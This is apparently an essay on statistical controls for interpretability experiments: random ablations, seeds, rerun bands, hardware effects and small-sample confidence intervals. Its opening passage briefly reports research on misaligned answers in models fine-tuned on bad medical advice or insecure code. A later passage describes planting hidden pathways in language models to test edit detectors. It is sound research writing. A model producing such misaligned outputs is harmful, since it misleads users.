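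Drake and Eberstadt also removed the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. Removing the persona direction derived from insecure code, another kind of harmful training data, did not eliminate the behaviour either. They compared ablations with similarly coherent answers, so broken text doesn't explain the drop. But the random ablation may still have changed the activations less than the real one did.

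### When one random draw misleads

Xu's larger models show how much random draws can differ. The task was induction, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B … A and should predict B. Xu looked for heads that attend to the token after the earlier A, removed them, and measured accuracy on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

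With a loose threshold for selecting heads, the first random draw gave a strange result in Pythia 1B. Accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%, as if removing random heads had made the model nine times better at induction. Xu then made eight more draws for each of three models:

| Model | Nothing removed | First random draw | Mean of eight others | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
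| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In OLMo 1B, the random draws of heads gave similar results, so any one of them would have been a fair control. In Pythia 1B, one draw could have suggested that removing random heads greatly improves the model, and another could have suggested that it nearly destroys the ability. Xu tried to find which heads caused the jump to 36.05% but could not identify a consistent mechanism.

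The selected heads still seem to matter more than randomly drawn ones. Removing all 11 reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy to zero, lower than for any of the nine random draws. With only nine draws, however, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10.

Xu recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. Under this rule, the number of draws depends on the result of the first. If the first draw in Pythia 1B had given 4%, the effect would have looked small and Xu would have had no reason to make another. Removing a few heads and rerunning the test takes little compute compared with training, so it makes more sense to fix the number of draws in advance and report all of them.

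Xu's main results use a stricter threshold, which selects three or four heads per model, and one random draw for each:

| Model | Nothing removed | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In OLMoE, the random heads account for a loss of 3.5 points out of 4.8. Xu explains this by saying that the affected layers contain many other heads involved in induction. That is plausible, but with a single random draw we can't tell whether the selection was just unlucky.

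A later test in the same paper removes eight or nine heads that attend to the preceding token, and induction again falls almost to zero. The random-control figures are the same as in the earlier test (4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%), although the edit now removes more heads. This suggests that both tests share one control. If so, the second test has no control that removes the same number of heads.

### Successful edits at the wrong location

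Researchers often edit a promising layer or set of heads and take the change in behaviour as evidence that the model stores something there. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined this reasoning with the layer-by-layer tracing method that Meng and colleagues had used to develop ROME. They point out that a successful edit at the suggested place doesn't show that a stronger tracing signal predicts a better edit, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place works better. According to the summary in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), Hase and colleagues found no correlation between localisation and editing success.

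Editing random locations is a fair control only if researchers repeat the whole search for the best vector at each location. Suppose the harbour team finds the best vector for layer 12 and then adds the same vector at layer 20. If the vector fails there, that may be because the team made it for layer 12.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted training methods that normally align a whole model with human preferences to search for the best possible edit at one chosen location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model, even though the usual evidence from editing appeared strong. They conclude that a targeted change in behaviour after a localised edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

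One example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often. The example also concerns edits that install a behaviour. Removing heads gives a different kind of evidence, because nobody has searched for the most effective way to remove either the selected heads or the random ones. If a model loses an ability without the selected heads but keeps it without random heads from the same layers, then it depends on the selected heads for the tested prompts, though other parts of the model may contribute too.

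A failed removal is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect", in which removing an important component leaves behaviour unchanged because other components can produce the same result. This redundancy may also help explain why edits succeed in so many places. That isn't a problem when a team only wants to correct a model, but it matters when the team uses the edit to argue that harbours are represented in layer 12.

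### The right answer through the wrong pathway

An edit at the right location can also work by triggering a computation that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this with prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", after which the model should predict "he". If replacing the activation for "king" with one from a prompt about a queen makes the model predict "she", researchers usually conclude that the activation carries gender and that the model reads gender from it.

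To create cases in which they knew this conclusion was wrong, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\max(0,\;u^\top x-b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later layer and $u$ is a fixed direction. They set $b$ above the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any of their test prompts. The unit's output is therefore zero on all these prompts, and the model behaves as before. An edit that pushes the activations outside their usual range can switch the unit on, and the unit may then push the model towards "she". Because Liu and Chen could turn off the planted units, they knew which successful edits depended on them.

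One study made about 1.4 million edits on gender and subject–verb agreement tasks. Checking whether an edited activation was unusually far from natural ones did not identify the edits that succeeded through the wrong pathway. Each distance measure's score was the probability that it ranked a wrong-pathway success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two common measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on gender and no higher than 0.62 on agreement.

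Their own test reruns the model with the edit, keeps every later neuron within the range seen in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If most of the preference disappears, the edit relied on unusual activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version of the test helped in most of these cases but not all.

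Searching for an effective edit makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen used a method that learns which direction to swap between two prompts to change the answer. On the gender task, when the planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. A random-direction control would not have revealed this. Random directions are chosen without a search that could lead to a pathway, so the learned edit can beat hundreds of them and still work for the wrong reason.

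A stricter control runs the search where it should fail. Liu and Chen excluded the direction that carried the genuine signal, along with the highest-variance directions, and searched again in the remaining space. The search still found edits that changed the answer, mostly through planted pathways. The harbour team could run the same control, and any success would be a reason to doubt its original result.

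Planted pathways show what can happen but not how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for successful final-token edits from the restricted search on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates rather than confirmed cases. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring, but the test can miss pathways in which each neuron's value is ordinary and only the combination is unusual.

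Transplants that use differences between averages avoid the search, but a high steering strength can also push activations out of their usual range, so it is sensible to use the lowest strength that works and apply the later-layer test at that strength. The concern applies more directly to ROME, which does involve a search.

### The same analysis on an untrained network

The controls described so far replace the edit, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes replacing the network. The researcher keeps the architecture, draws new random weights, repeats the complete analysis and records the score. Repeating this for many random networks gives a null distribution of scores, and the rank formula then gives the p-value.

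The paper applies this to probes on BERT, an older language model, with 20 randomised copies. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes at every layer of the trained model recognised favourable reviews much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Probes can work on a random network because it still turns different words into different activations, and the words alone reveal much of the sentiment. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers outperformed those on the random networks.

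The sentiment test found no significant effect, but it had little power to detect one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer has to beat all 20 to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Correcting for a search over BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks. The later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, which suggests that they may have learned something relevant.

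Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. To test a probe that predicts a place's location from its name, the paper kept Pythia-160M's learned word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The probe did better on the trained model's final layers than on the randomised ones. This comparison separates what the layers have learned from what the word vectors already contain, which a comparison with a fully random network cannot do.

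An untrained recipient is a poor control for the transplant itself. It writes gibberish whatever the team adds, so the transplant is certain to do better in the trained model. An untrained model is a more useful control for the evidence behind the edit, such as probe accuracy, the score that picked the layer, or the interpretation of a feature. This control matters particularly for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *The Dead Salmons* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features even in randomly initialised transformers. If a team transplants an SAE feature because its strongest examples all mention harbours, those examples alone don't show that the model learned the concept.

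A comparison with a random network tests how much the model's training contributes to the result. To test the contribution of the SAE's training, the team uses a random dictionary: they keep the trained model but fix the SAE's feature directions at random values, then repeat the interpretation and the edit. If the random features are as easy to label and as effective in an edit as the learned ones, the learned dictionary has added nothing that these tests can detect.

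*The Dead Salmons* itself calls fixing such artefacts "a very low bar for interpretability". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and several incompatible explanations can fit what it does. A probe for *harbour* could easily outperform probes on a thousand untrained networks because the trained model represents water, travel, or just the difference between nouns and verbs.

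## Repeating the experiment with different seeds

Suppose the harbour team's transplant beats all its controls. A reviewer asks for more seeds, so the team regenerates the stories with five different seeds, and each time the judge finds a harbour in 38 to 42% of the stories. The random choice of words evidently made little difference. But all five rounds used the same two models and the same fitted map, which also depended on random numbers.

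### What a seed can change

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Claim that requires varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights, order of the training text | Separately trained models represent the concept alike |
| Adapter initialisation and data order | Starting weights of a LoRA adapter, order of the fine-tuning examples | This fine-tuning recipe causes the change |
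| SAE training | Initial dictionary, order of the activations | The model has this feature |
| Data split | Concepts and texts that fit the map | The method works beyond the chosen examples |
| Text sampling | Words the model happens to pick | This edited model shows the behaviour at this rate |
| Hardware | Rounding in the arithmetic | Other people will get the same numbers |

A team rarely has to vary everything in the table. If it claims that a vector from one specific model works in another specific model, it needs new samples of the words used to fit the map and new samples of stories. It needs new pretraining runs only if it claims that separately trained models in general organise the concept in the same way.

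"Three seeds" in a paper can refer to any of these rows. Liu and Chen ran their larger models with planted pathways under three seeds, which changed the split of the prompts, the planted directions and the starting point of the search for an edit. The language models were the same each time, apart from the planted units.

A seed may control less than researchers expect. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model many times to see how much the results differed. In their first run, the seed fixed the order of the training examples but not the adapter's starting weights. For later runs, they set the seed before the program built the model, so it controlled both.

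### Five rounds of sampling on one trained model

Let a result vary with standard deviation $\sigma_T$ from one training run to the next, and with $\sigma_S$ from one round of sampling to the next. With $K$ training runs and $n$ rounds of sampling on each, the variance of the average has the same form as for random control directions:

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{Kn}.$$

More rounds on a single model shrink only the second term. They give no information about the first, because every round uses the same trained weights. Suppose $\sigma_T$ is 4 percentage points and $\sigma_S$ is 2. Five rounds on one model give an apparent standard error of 0.9 points, but the standard error is 4.1 points when the average is used to estimate what the training recipe does. Running one round on each of five trained models reduces this to 2.0 points with the same number of stories.

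Five rounds on one model are enough when the claim concerns only that model, for example because a company is about to release it.

Differences between training runs can easily exceed the sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they built five more training sets before retraining one configuration with only the seed changed. The seed determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The test questions stayed the same and the models always output the most probable token, so random text sampling could not contribute to differences between runs.

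| Seed | Score | Answers without the requested final line | Logic questions | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 56.2 | 1.00 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 35.6 | 1.00 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 54.0 | 1.00 |

The three runs' scores span 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. They put the sampling error of a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points and conclude that training variance was roughly twice as large. That ratio is uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The estimate is 4.4 points, but if scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 2.3 to 28 points.

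The model with seed 43 left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, so its low score may be a poor measure of how well it could reason. In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead of "true". Its results on the other statements stayed the same. The success rate of an edit could change for similar reasons if a new training run makes the recipient more or less likely to give a definite answer.

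To find out how many runs they would have needed, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the standard formula for comparing two averages. Detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with 90% power takes about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe. With $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, their largest effect (6.3 points) would have needed 11 runs per recipe and an effect of 3.2 points would have needed 40. They could afford neither.

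Three runs are plenty to show the change in reasoning language because the effect is so large. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while all three retrained models did so throughout.

### Building a rerun band

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's internals. Two copies fine-tuned with the same recipe would differ from each other, so Chen and colleagues measure that difference and use it as a baseline for the difference between the base model and a fine-tuned copy. Researchers often compare the base model with only one fine-tuned copy and attribute every difference to the training.

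They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, using three methods to train it to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate correct examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, used here to reward correct calls. The SFT and DPO runs trained LoRA adapters, while the GRPO runs changed all the model's weights.

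The measurement starts with a graph of which features are active together. Chen and colleagues ran each model on 500 ordinary texts and took the activations at the last token in layers 14 and 22. They passed these through two SAEs trained on the base model, each with 32,768 features, of which 50 can be active at once. For feature $i$ in layer 14 and feature $j$ in layer 22, with activations $z_i(x)$ and $z_j(x)$ on text $x$, the strength of the connection is

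$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_x z_i(x)\,z_j(x).$$

The sum includes only the 2,000 largest products for each text. The 10,000 strongest connections, called edges, make up the graph.

The next step is to compare two graphs. If $E$ and $E'$ are their sets of edges, the displacement is

$$D=1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}.$$

Two identical graphs have a displacement of 0. Replacing $x$ of the 10,000 edges gives a displacement of $D=2x/(10{,}000+x)$, so a displacement of 0.06 corresponds to replacing about 310 edges.

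Chen and colleagues then trained each recipe several times with different seeds. Four runs give four distances from the base and six distances between pairs of runs. The range of those six distances is the rerun band. A run is outside the band if its distance from the base is greater than all six.

| Recipe | Distances between reruns | Distances from the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
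| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The fifth SFT run on Qwen is the original one, which is not part of the band.)

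On both models, the change SFT makes is clearly larger than the difference between SFT runs with different seeds. But two SFT runs of Qwen still differ from each other by more than half as much as either differs from the base model, so a researcher who studied only one run would attribute many accidental changes to the recipe.

The band of distances between reruns has to come from the training recipe being tested. When Chen and colleagues repeated SFT with all weights trainable, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, farther than the LoRA runs were from the base. The fully trained models were 0.308 to 0.319 from the base, still above their own band.

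The DPO runs were at the edge of their band at all three lengths of training. Their average displacement barely rose, from 0.0327 at 12 steps to 0.0342 at 60, and the number of runs outside the band showed no consistent trend with training length. Changing the DPO seed did not change the order of the examples, so the band left out one source of variation. When the order was shuffled for each run, the standard deviation of the distances between 29-step runs rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and none of the four runs was outside the band.

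GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks from 53% to about 89%, but the graph showed no change beyond the differences between reruns. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change. The graph came from general text rather than from the task, and the range of rerun differences was wide because it mixed runs of 100 to 300 steps and one run with a different reward.

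A result inside the band can also hide a change that all the runs share. Suppose every run replaces $x$ of the base's edges, and any two runs share a fraction $s$ of their replacements. The two runs then differ in $2x(1-s)$ edges. For GRPO, the distances between runs roughly equal the distances from the base, so $s$ is about 50%, compared with about 70% for SFT.

Some of that agreement may have little to do with what the model learned, because an edge just above the 10,000 cut-off is likely to drop out after any change to the weights. Adding random changes of a similar size to the base model's weights would show how much agreement the cut-off produces by itself.

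### What four or twenty runs can certify

Chen and colleagues report $z=-17.8$ for the SFT run they examined first, meaning that the graph's similarity to the base was 17.8 standard deviations below the average similarity between reruns. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such a value would be about $10^{-70}$, but four reruns are far too few to support a probability that small.

To get a valid probability, Chen and colleagues assume that the base is exchangeable with the reruns, meaning that without labels, the base would be as likely as any rerun to occupy a given position among the models. A model is the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any two of those others are from each other. At most one model can be the odd one out. If $A$ and $B$ both were, then each would have to be farther than the other from any third model $C$.

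With $k$ reruns and the base there are $k+1$ models, and under exchangeability each has the same chance of being the odd one out. The chance that it is the base is therefore at most

$$p=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With four reruns, this bound is 0.2 even if all four are very far from the base. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, just as it takes 19 random control edits, but here all 19 must be outside the band. If the claim rests on one run chosen in advance, the bound is slightly weaker, at $1/k$.

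Four runs give six pairwise distances, but each run contributes to three of them, so they are not six independent measurements. Chen and colleagues therefore use $z$ only to describe how large the gap is.

A $z$ score can also mislead when rounding makes the band look too narrow. An earlier draft reported $z=-30.7$ for another similarity measure. The program had stored the similarities to four decimal places, and the 15 values in the band included only three different numbers. Their standard deviation was smaller than the rounding step of 0.0001, so the score mostly reflected rounding. Chen and colleagues now calculate $z$ only when the standard deviation is larger than the rounding step.

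They later trained 20 SFT models. The models' distances from the base ranged from 0.0571 to 0.0635, and the 190 pairwise distances between reruns ranged from 0.0298 to 0.0390. All 20 distances from the base were larger than any distance between reruns, which gives $p\le 1/21$, or about 0.048.

This probability still assumes that the base and the runs are exchangeable, which can't literally be true because every run starts from the base. If training scattered the runs at random around the base, the base would usually be closer to each run than the runs are to one another. It would then be the odd one out less often than the formula allows, making the test conservative. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this holds for their graphs, and they call exchangeability a modelling choice.

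Comparing two recipes avoids treating the base as a rerun. Suppose four runs of one recipe all have larger displacements than four runs of another. There are 70 ways to assign eight runs to the two recipes, four to each, and only two of them put the four largest values in the same group. If the recipes made no difference, the chance of this separation would be at most 2/70, or 1/35. With three runs of each recipe, there are 20 ways to assign them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 1/10. A team that says in advance which recipe will have larger displacements can halve both figures.

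At 29 steps, the SFT displacements ranged from 0.0571 to 0.0615 and the DPO displacements from 0.0317 to 0.0356, so the 1/35 figure applies, although Chen and colleagues calculated it only after seeing the results. It shows that these two recipes move the graph by different amounts, but it can't show that the difference comes from using imitation rather than preferences, because the SFT runs also used other data and a learning rate ten times higher.

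The harbour team could use the same comparison to support a claim that fine-tuning on sea stories makes a model a better donor. It could fine-tune four models on sea stories and four on other stories, transplant the vector from each, and compare the two sets of results. Running the stories again with new sampling seeds would make each of the eight results more precise but would not lower the 1/35.

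A graph can fall outside its band even if the model computes its answers the same way. Chen and colleagues tested for a change in computation by corrupting the features whose connections had changed. Those features mattered to the output, but the test did not consistently show that they mattered more after SFT than before, so the claim covers only which features are active together.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder's seed

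Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their features. If the harbour team finds a harbour feature in one SAE, a second SAE trained on the same activations may not contain it.

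A feature with a strong statistical result can still depend on the seed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nasermoghadasi in which 146 features passed a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. The feature with the largest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. Such a test can rule out chance in the choice of texts, but it doesn't check whether the result holds across seeds.

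Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, offer a partial explanation, which Chen and colleagues also summarise: individual features change with the seed, but the space they span is stable. For example, one SAE might have separate features for ships and for coastlines, while another divides the same two-dimensional space along different lines. A claim that the information about harbours is in that space could hold for both SAEs, even though no feature in one matches a feature in the other. The claim is informative only if the space is small, because a dictionary with more features than the model has dimensions can span the model's whole activation space.

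Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Ablating archetypes* that SAEs can appear stable merely because of how they were initialised. This makes it more plausible that McCann's Pythia dictionaries match closely because they started from the same dictionary. Chanin (2026) found in *Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?* that SAE benchmark scores varied more between seeds than people had assumed.

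A team that wants to transplant an SAE feature should train several SAEs with different seeds and repeat the whole procedure with each, including the search for the feature. It can't reuse the feature's number in another SAE because the numbering is arbitrary. If the effect appears with only one SAE, the team may still have a useful steering vector, but it has weak grounds for calling the feature a natural unit of the model.

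Some claims can be supported without a trained SAE. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with random feature directions, and SFT stood out about as much as before. They drew only one random dictionary, but all 20 SFT runs also fell outside the bands for two measures computed directly from the activations. The evidence that SFT changes the activations therefore doesn't depend on the SAE's seed, but their description of the features involved does, because the random directions have no names to compare.

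### The same seed on another graphics card

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can still give different results. Chen and colleagues found this when they rebuilt the base model's graph on newer hardware. The new graph had a displacement of 0.0367 from the old one, about the same as the displacement between two SFT runs with different seeds.

They checked four of the older graphs. Each came out identical to the last bit on the type of graphics card that had originally produced it. On a newer H200 card, the displacement was between 0.030 and 0.037. The likely cause is low-precision arithmetic, which rounds differently on different cards and can change the order of edges near the 10,000 cut-off.

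In Chen and colleagues' original analysis, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose with training, from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60. But the base graph came from one type of card and the DPO graphs from others. When they built all the graphs on one type, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim that longer training mattered. In both analyses, SFT's distance from the base was much larger than the band.

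Training can vary even under a fixed seed. Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice on one machine with the same seed, using an old and a new version of their program. The two runs agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged, even though they received identical batches of data. The old version also failed to reproduce its own earlier run on another machine with the same model of card. Part of any rerun band for this recipe therefore comes from the hardware, and that part belongs in the band when the band is meant to show what a second run would give.

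Liu and Chen found a larger effect in an experiment with GPT-2. They ran one configuration of their planted-pathway test on a consumer card and again on an H20, a card for data centres, with the same code and seed:

| Measurement | Consumer card | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful edits that relied on a planted pathway | 246 of 1,024 | 66 of 853 |
| Score of one distance-based detector | 0.72 | 0.51 |
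| Score of their own later-layer test | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The distance-based detector fell from fairly useful to no better than guessing, which scores 0.5. Liu and Chen attribute the changes to matrix decompositions and the search for effective edits, which can both give different solutions on different hardware. A tiny rounding difference can lead a search to a completely different direction. When they scored all edits, including unsuccessful ones, their own test gave almost the same result on both cards.

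They therefore report only averages over many configurations. In the larger models, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, average scores on their later-layer test usually differed by only a few hundredths between seeds. That is reassuring about the averages, but any single configuration can be far from them.

A transplant that uses a fitted rotation has the same weak points. If the harbour team fitted the rotation on too few concepts, the undetermined part may come out differently on another card. The team should run the transplant and its controls on the same type of card, so that hardware can't account for the difference between them. Repeating the complete comparison on another type would show whether the difference appears there too.

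### Models that exist as a single run

Most large models come from a single training run. If every claim about a model's internals required several pretraining runs, researchers could say almost nothing about the models people use.

Tulu 3, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, shows how hard it can be to get reruns with different seeds. Its developers released one model for each stage of training. Chen and colleagues looked for a second model from the DPO stage but found none, and they estimated that training two or three would take more computing time than their whole study. The closest thing to a rerun was a pair of models from the final stage, which also differed in their training algorithm. Even if those two had been proper reruns, their bound would be 1/3. The band from the small Qwen models can't be used instead, because it describes a different training recipe.

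Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers this objection and replies that being hard to investigate does not make a question less important. Besides the missing seeds, existing models reflect commercial and research interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. But researchers can use families such as Pythia, which has nine versions with different seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million weights.

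Trott used all 36 of these models to study attention heads that attend to the preceding token. A head's score was the average share of its attention that went to that token in ten English stories. Trott used an ordinary laptop to measure these scores at 16 points during training.

In models of every size, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The curves of the strongest head over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less convincing evidence than the fact that the rise came at about the same step in all the models.

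The location of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-weight models, the strongest ones were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A researcher who had studied only one of these models could have predicted when the heads would appear in the others, but not always where. Trott measured only what the heads attend to and did not test whether the models use the heads in the same way to make predictions.

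This answers the objection only in part. Results from models with up to 410 million weights may not hold for models twenty times larger, and a small model may be unable to do the task. A team that studies a large model with a single pretraining run can still repeat every step it runs itself, including the fine-tuning, the SAE and the map, but it should limit its claim to that model.

The harbour team could also test the broader claim on the nine versions of Pythia-410M. Each can be the donor or the recipient, which gives 72 transplants. If the vector works in most of them, that supports the view that models of this kind learn similar representations of harbours. All 72 results come from the same nine models, though, so one unusual model would affect 16 results.

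## What a handful of concepts or prompts can show

The 72 transplants between versions of Pythia would all involve one concept, *harbour*. Showing that the method transfers concepts in general requires testing a sample of them, but researchers often test so few that luck could explain the result.

### An interval for nine answers in fifteen

In the medical experiment, nine of the model's 15 answers (60%) stayed safe after the transplant, but 15 other questions of the same kind would probably give a different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the 60% figure could be. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

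For rates, the Wilson interval works well even with few answers. If $k$ of $n$ answers succeed and $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

If 9 of 15 answers are safe after the edit, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of safe answers runs from 36% to 80%.

The usual advice in 2024, given in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), was to report a score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the advice on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian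 interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

| Method | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 35–85% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 36–80% | 80–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact, but wide) | 32–84% | 78–100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 35–80% | 79–100% |

The methods nearly agree at 9 of 15. At 15 of 15, the central limit formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that 15 good answers prove the edit never fails.

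Specialists still disagree about other cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. For the difference between two conditions tested on the same items, however, Arawjo favoured an older method by Bonett and Price over the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues propose, because it performed better in the worst simulated cases. Specialists also disagree about the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the result varies. Miller considered it unnecessary for simple averages, while Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo found that it usually gives overly narrow intervals in small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, largely fixed this problem by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure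 to the data before resampling.

None of these intervals accounts for a judge model's mistakes. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores gave too many false positives even when the judge agreed closely with people. With five-point ratings, the problem was worst at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers often cite as proof that a judge is reliable.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human grades to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge finds a harbour in 40% of 200 stories. People also grade 40 of those stories, chosen at random. In that sample, the judge's rate is 45% and the human rate is 35%. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the 10-point difference from 40% and estimates 30%. The interval must also include the uncertainty of that correction.

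### Five concepts that all move the right way

Suppose the team transplants five held-out concepts, and each appears in more stories than it does with a random vector. If the transplanted vectors were no better than random ones, each concept would be as likely to do worse as better, and the chance that all five did better would be $1/2^5$, or 1/32. A two-sided sign test also includes the case in which all five do worse, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With only five concepts, the p-value on this test therefore can't be as low as 0.05, however well the transplant works.

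Six out of six gives 0.031. With ten concepts, the team can afford one failure (0.021) but not two (0.11).

The sign test ignores the size of each effect. A t-test uses the sizes and can give a much smaller p-value, but it assumes the effects are roughly normally distributed, which five values are too few to check.

Two tests can give a p-value below 0.05 with five concepts. If the team wrote down in advance that only increases would count, it can use a one-sided test, which gives 0.031. The "mid-p" version of the two-sided test counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, so it also gives 0.031. Arawjo recommends a mid-p test for yes-or-no results on the same items, but Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. With five concepts, a useless transplant would come out significant on the mid-p test 6.25% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

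The same arithmetic applies to the medical answers. The model gave 14 safe answers without an edit and 9 with the transplant. In the best case for the claim, five questions went from safe to not safe and none went the other way, so the p-value is again 0.0625. The random direction left 12 answers safe, so the lowest possible p-value for the transplant against it is 0.25.

### Two hundred answers from five concepts

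The team could write 40 prompts for each of its five concepts and collect 200 answers. But all 40 answers for *desert* depend on the same transplanted vector, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between concepts. With $m$ prompts per concept, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor known as the design effect:

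$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, and the 200 answers carry as much information as about 16 independent ones (200/12.7).

| Concepts | Prompts for each | Answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 16 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Five concepts can never provide more than 5/0.3, or about 17, however many prompts the team writes.

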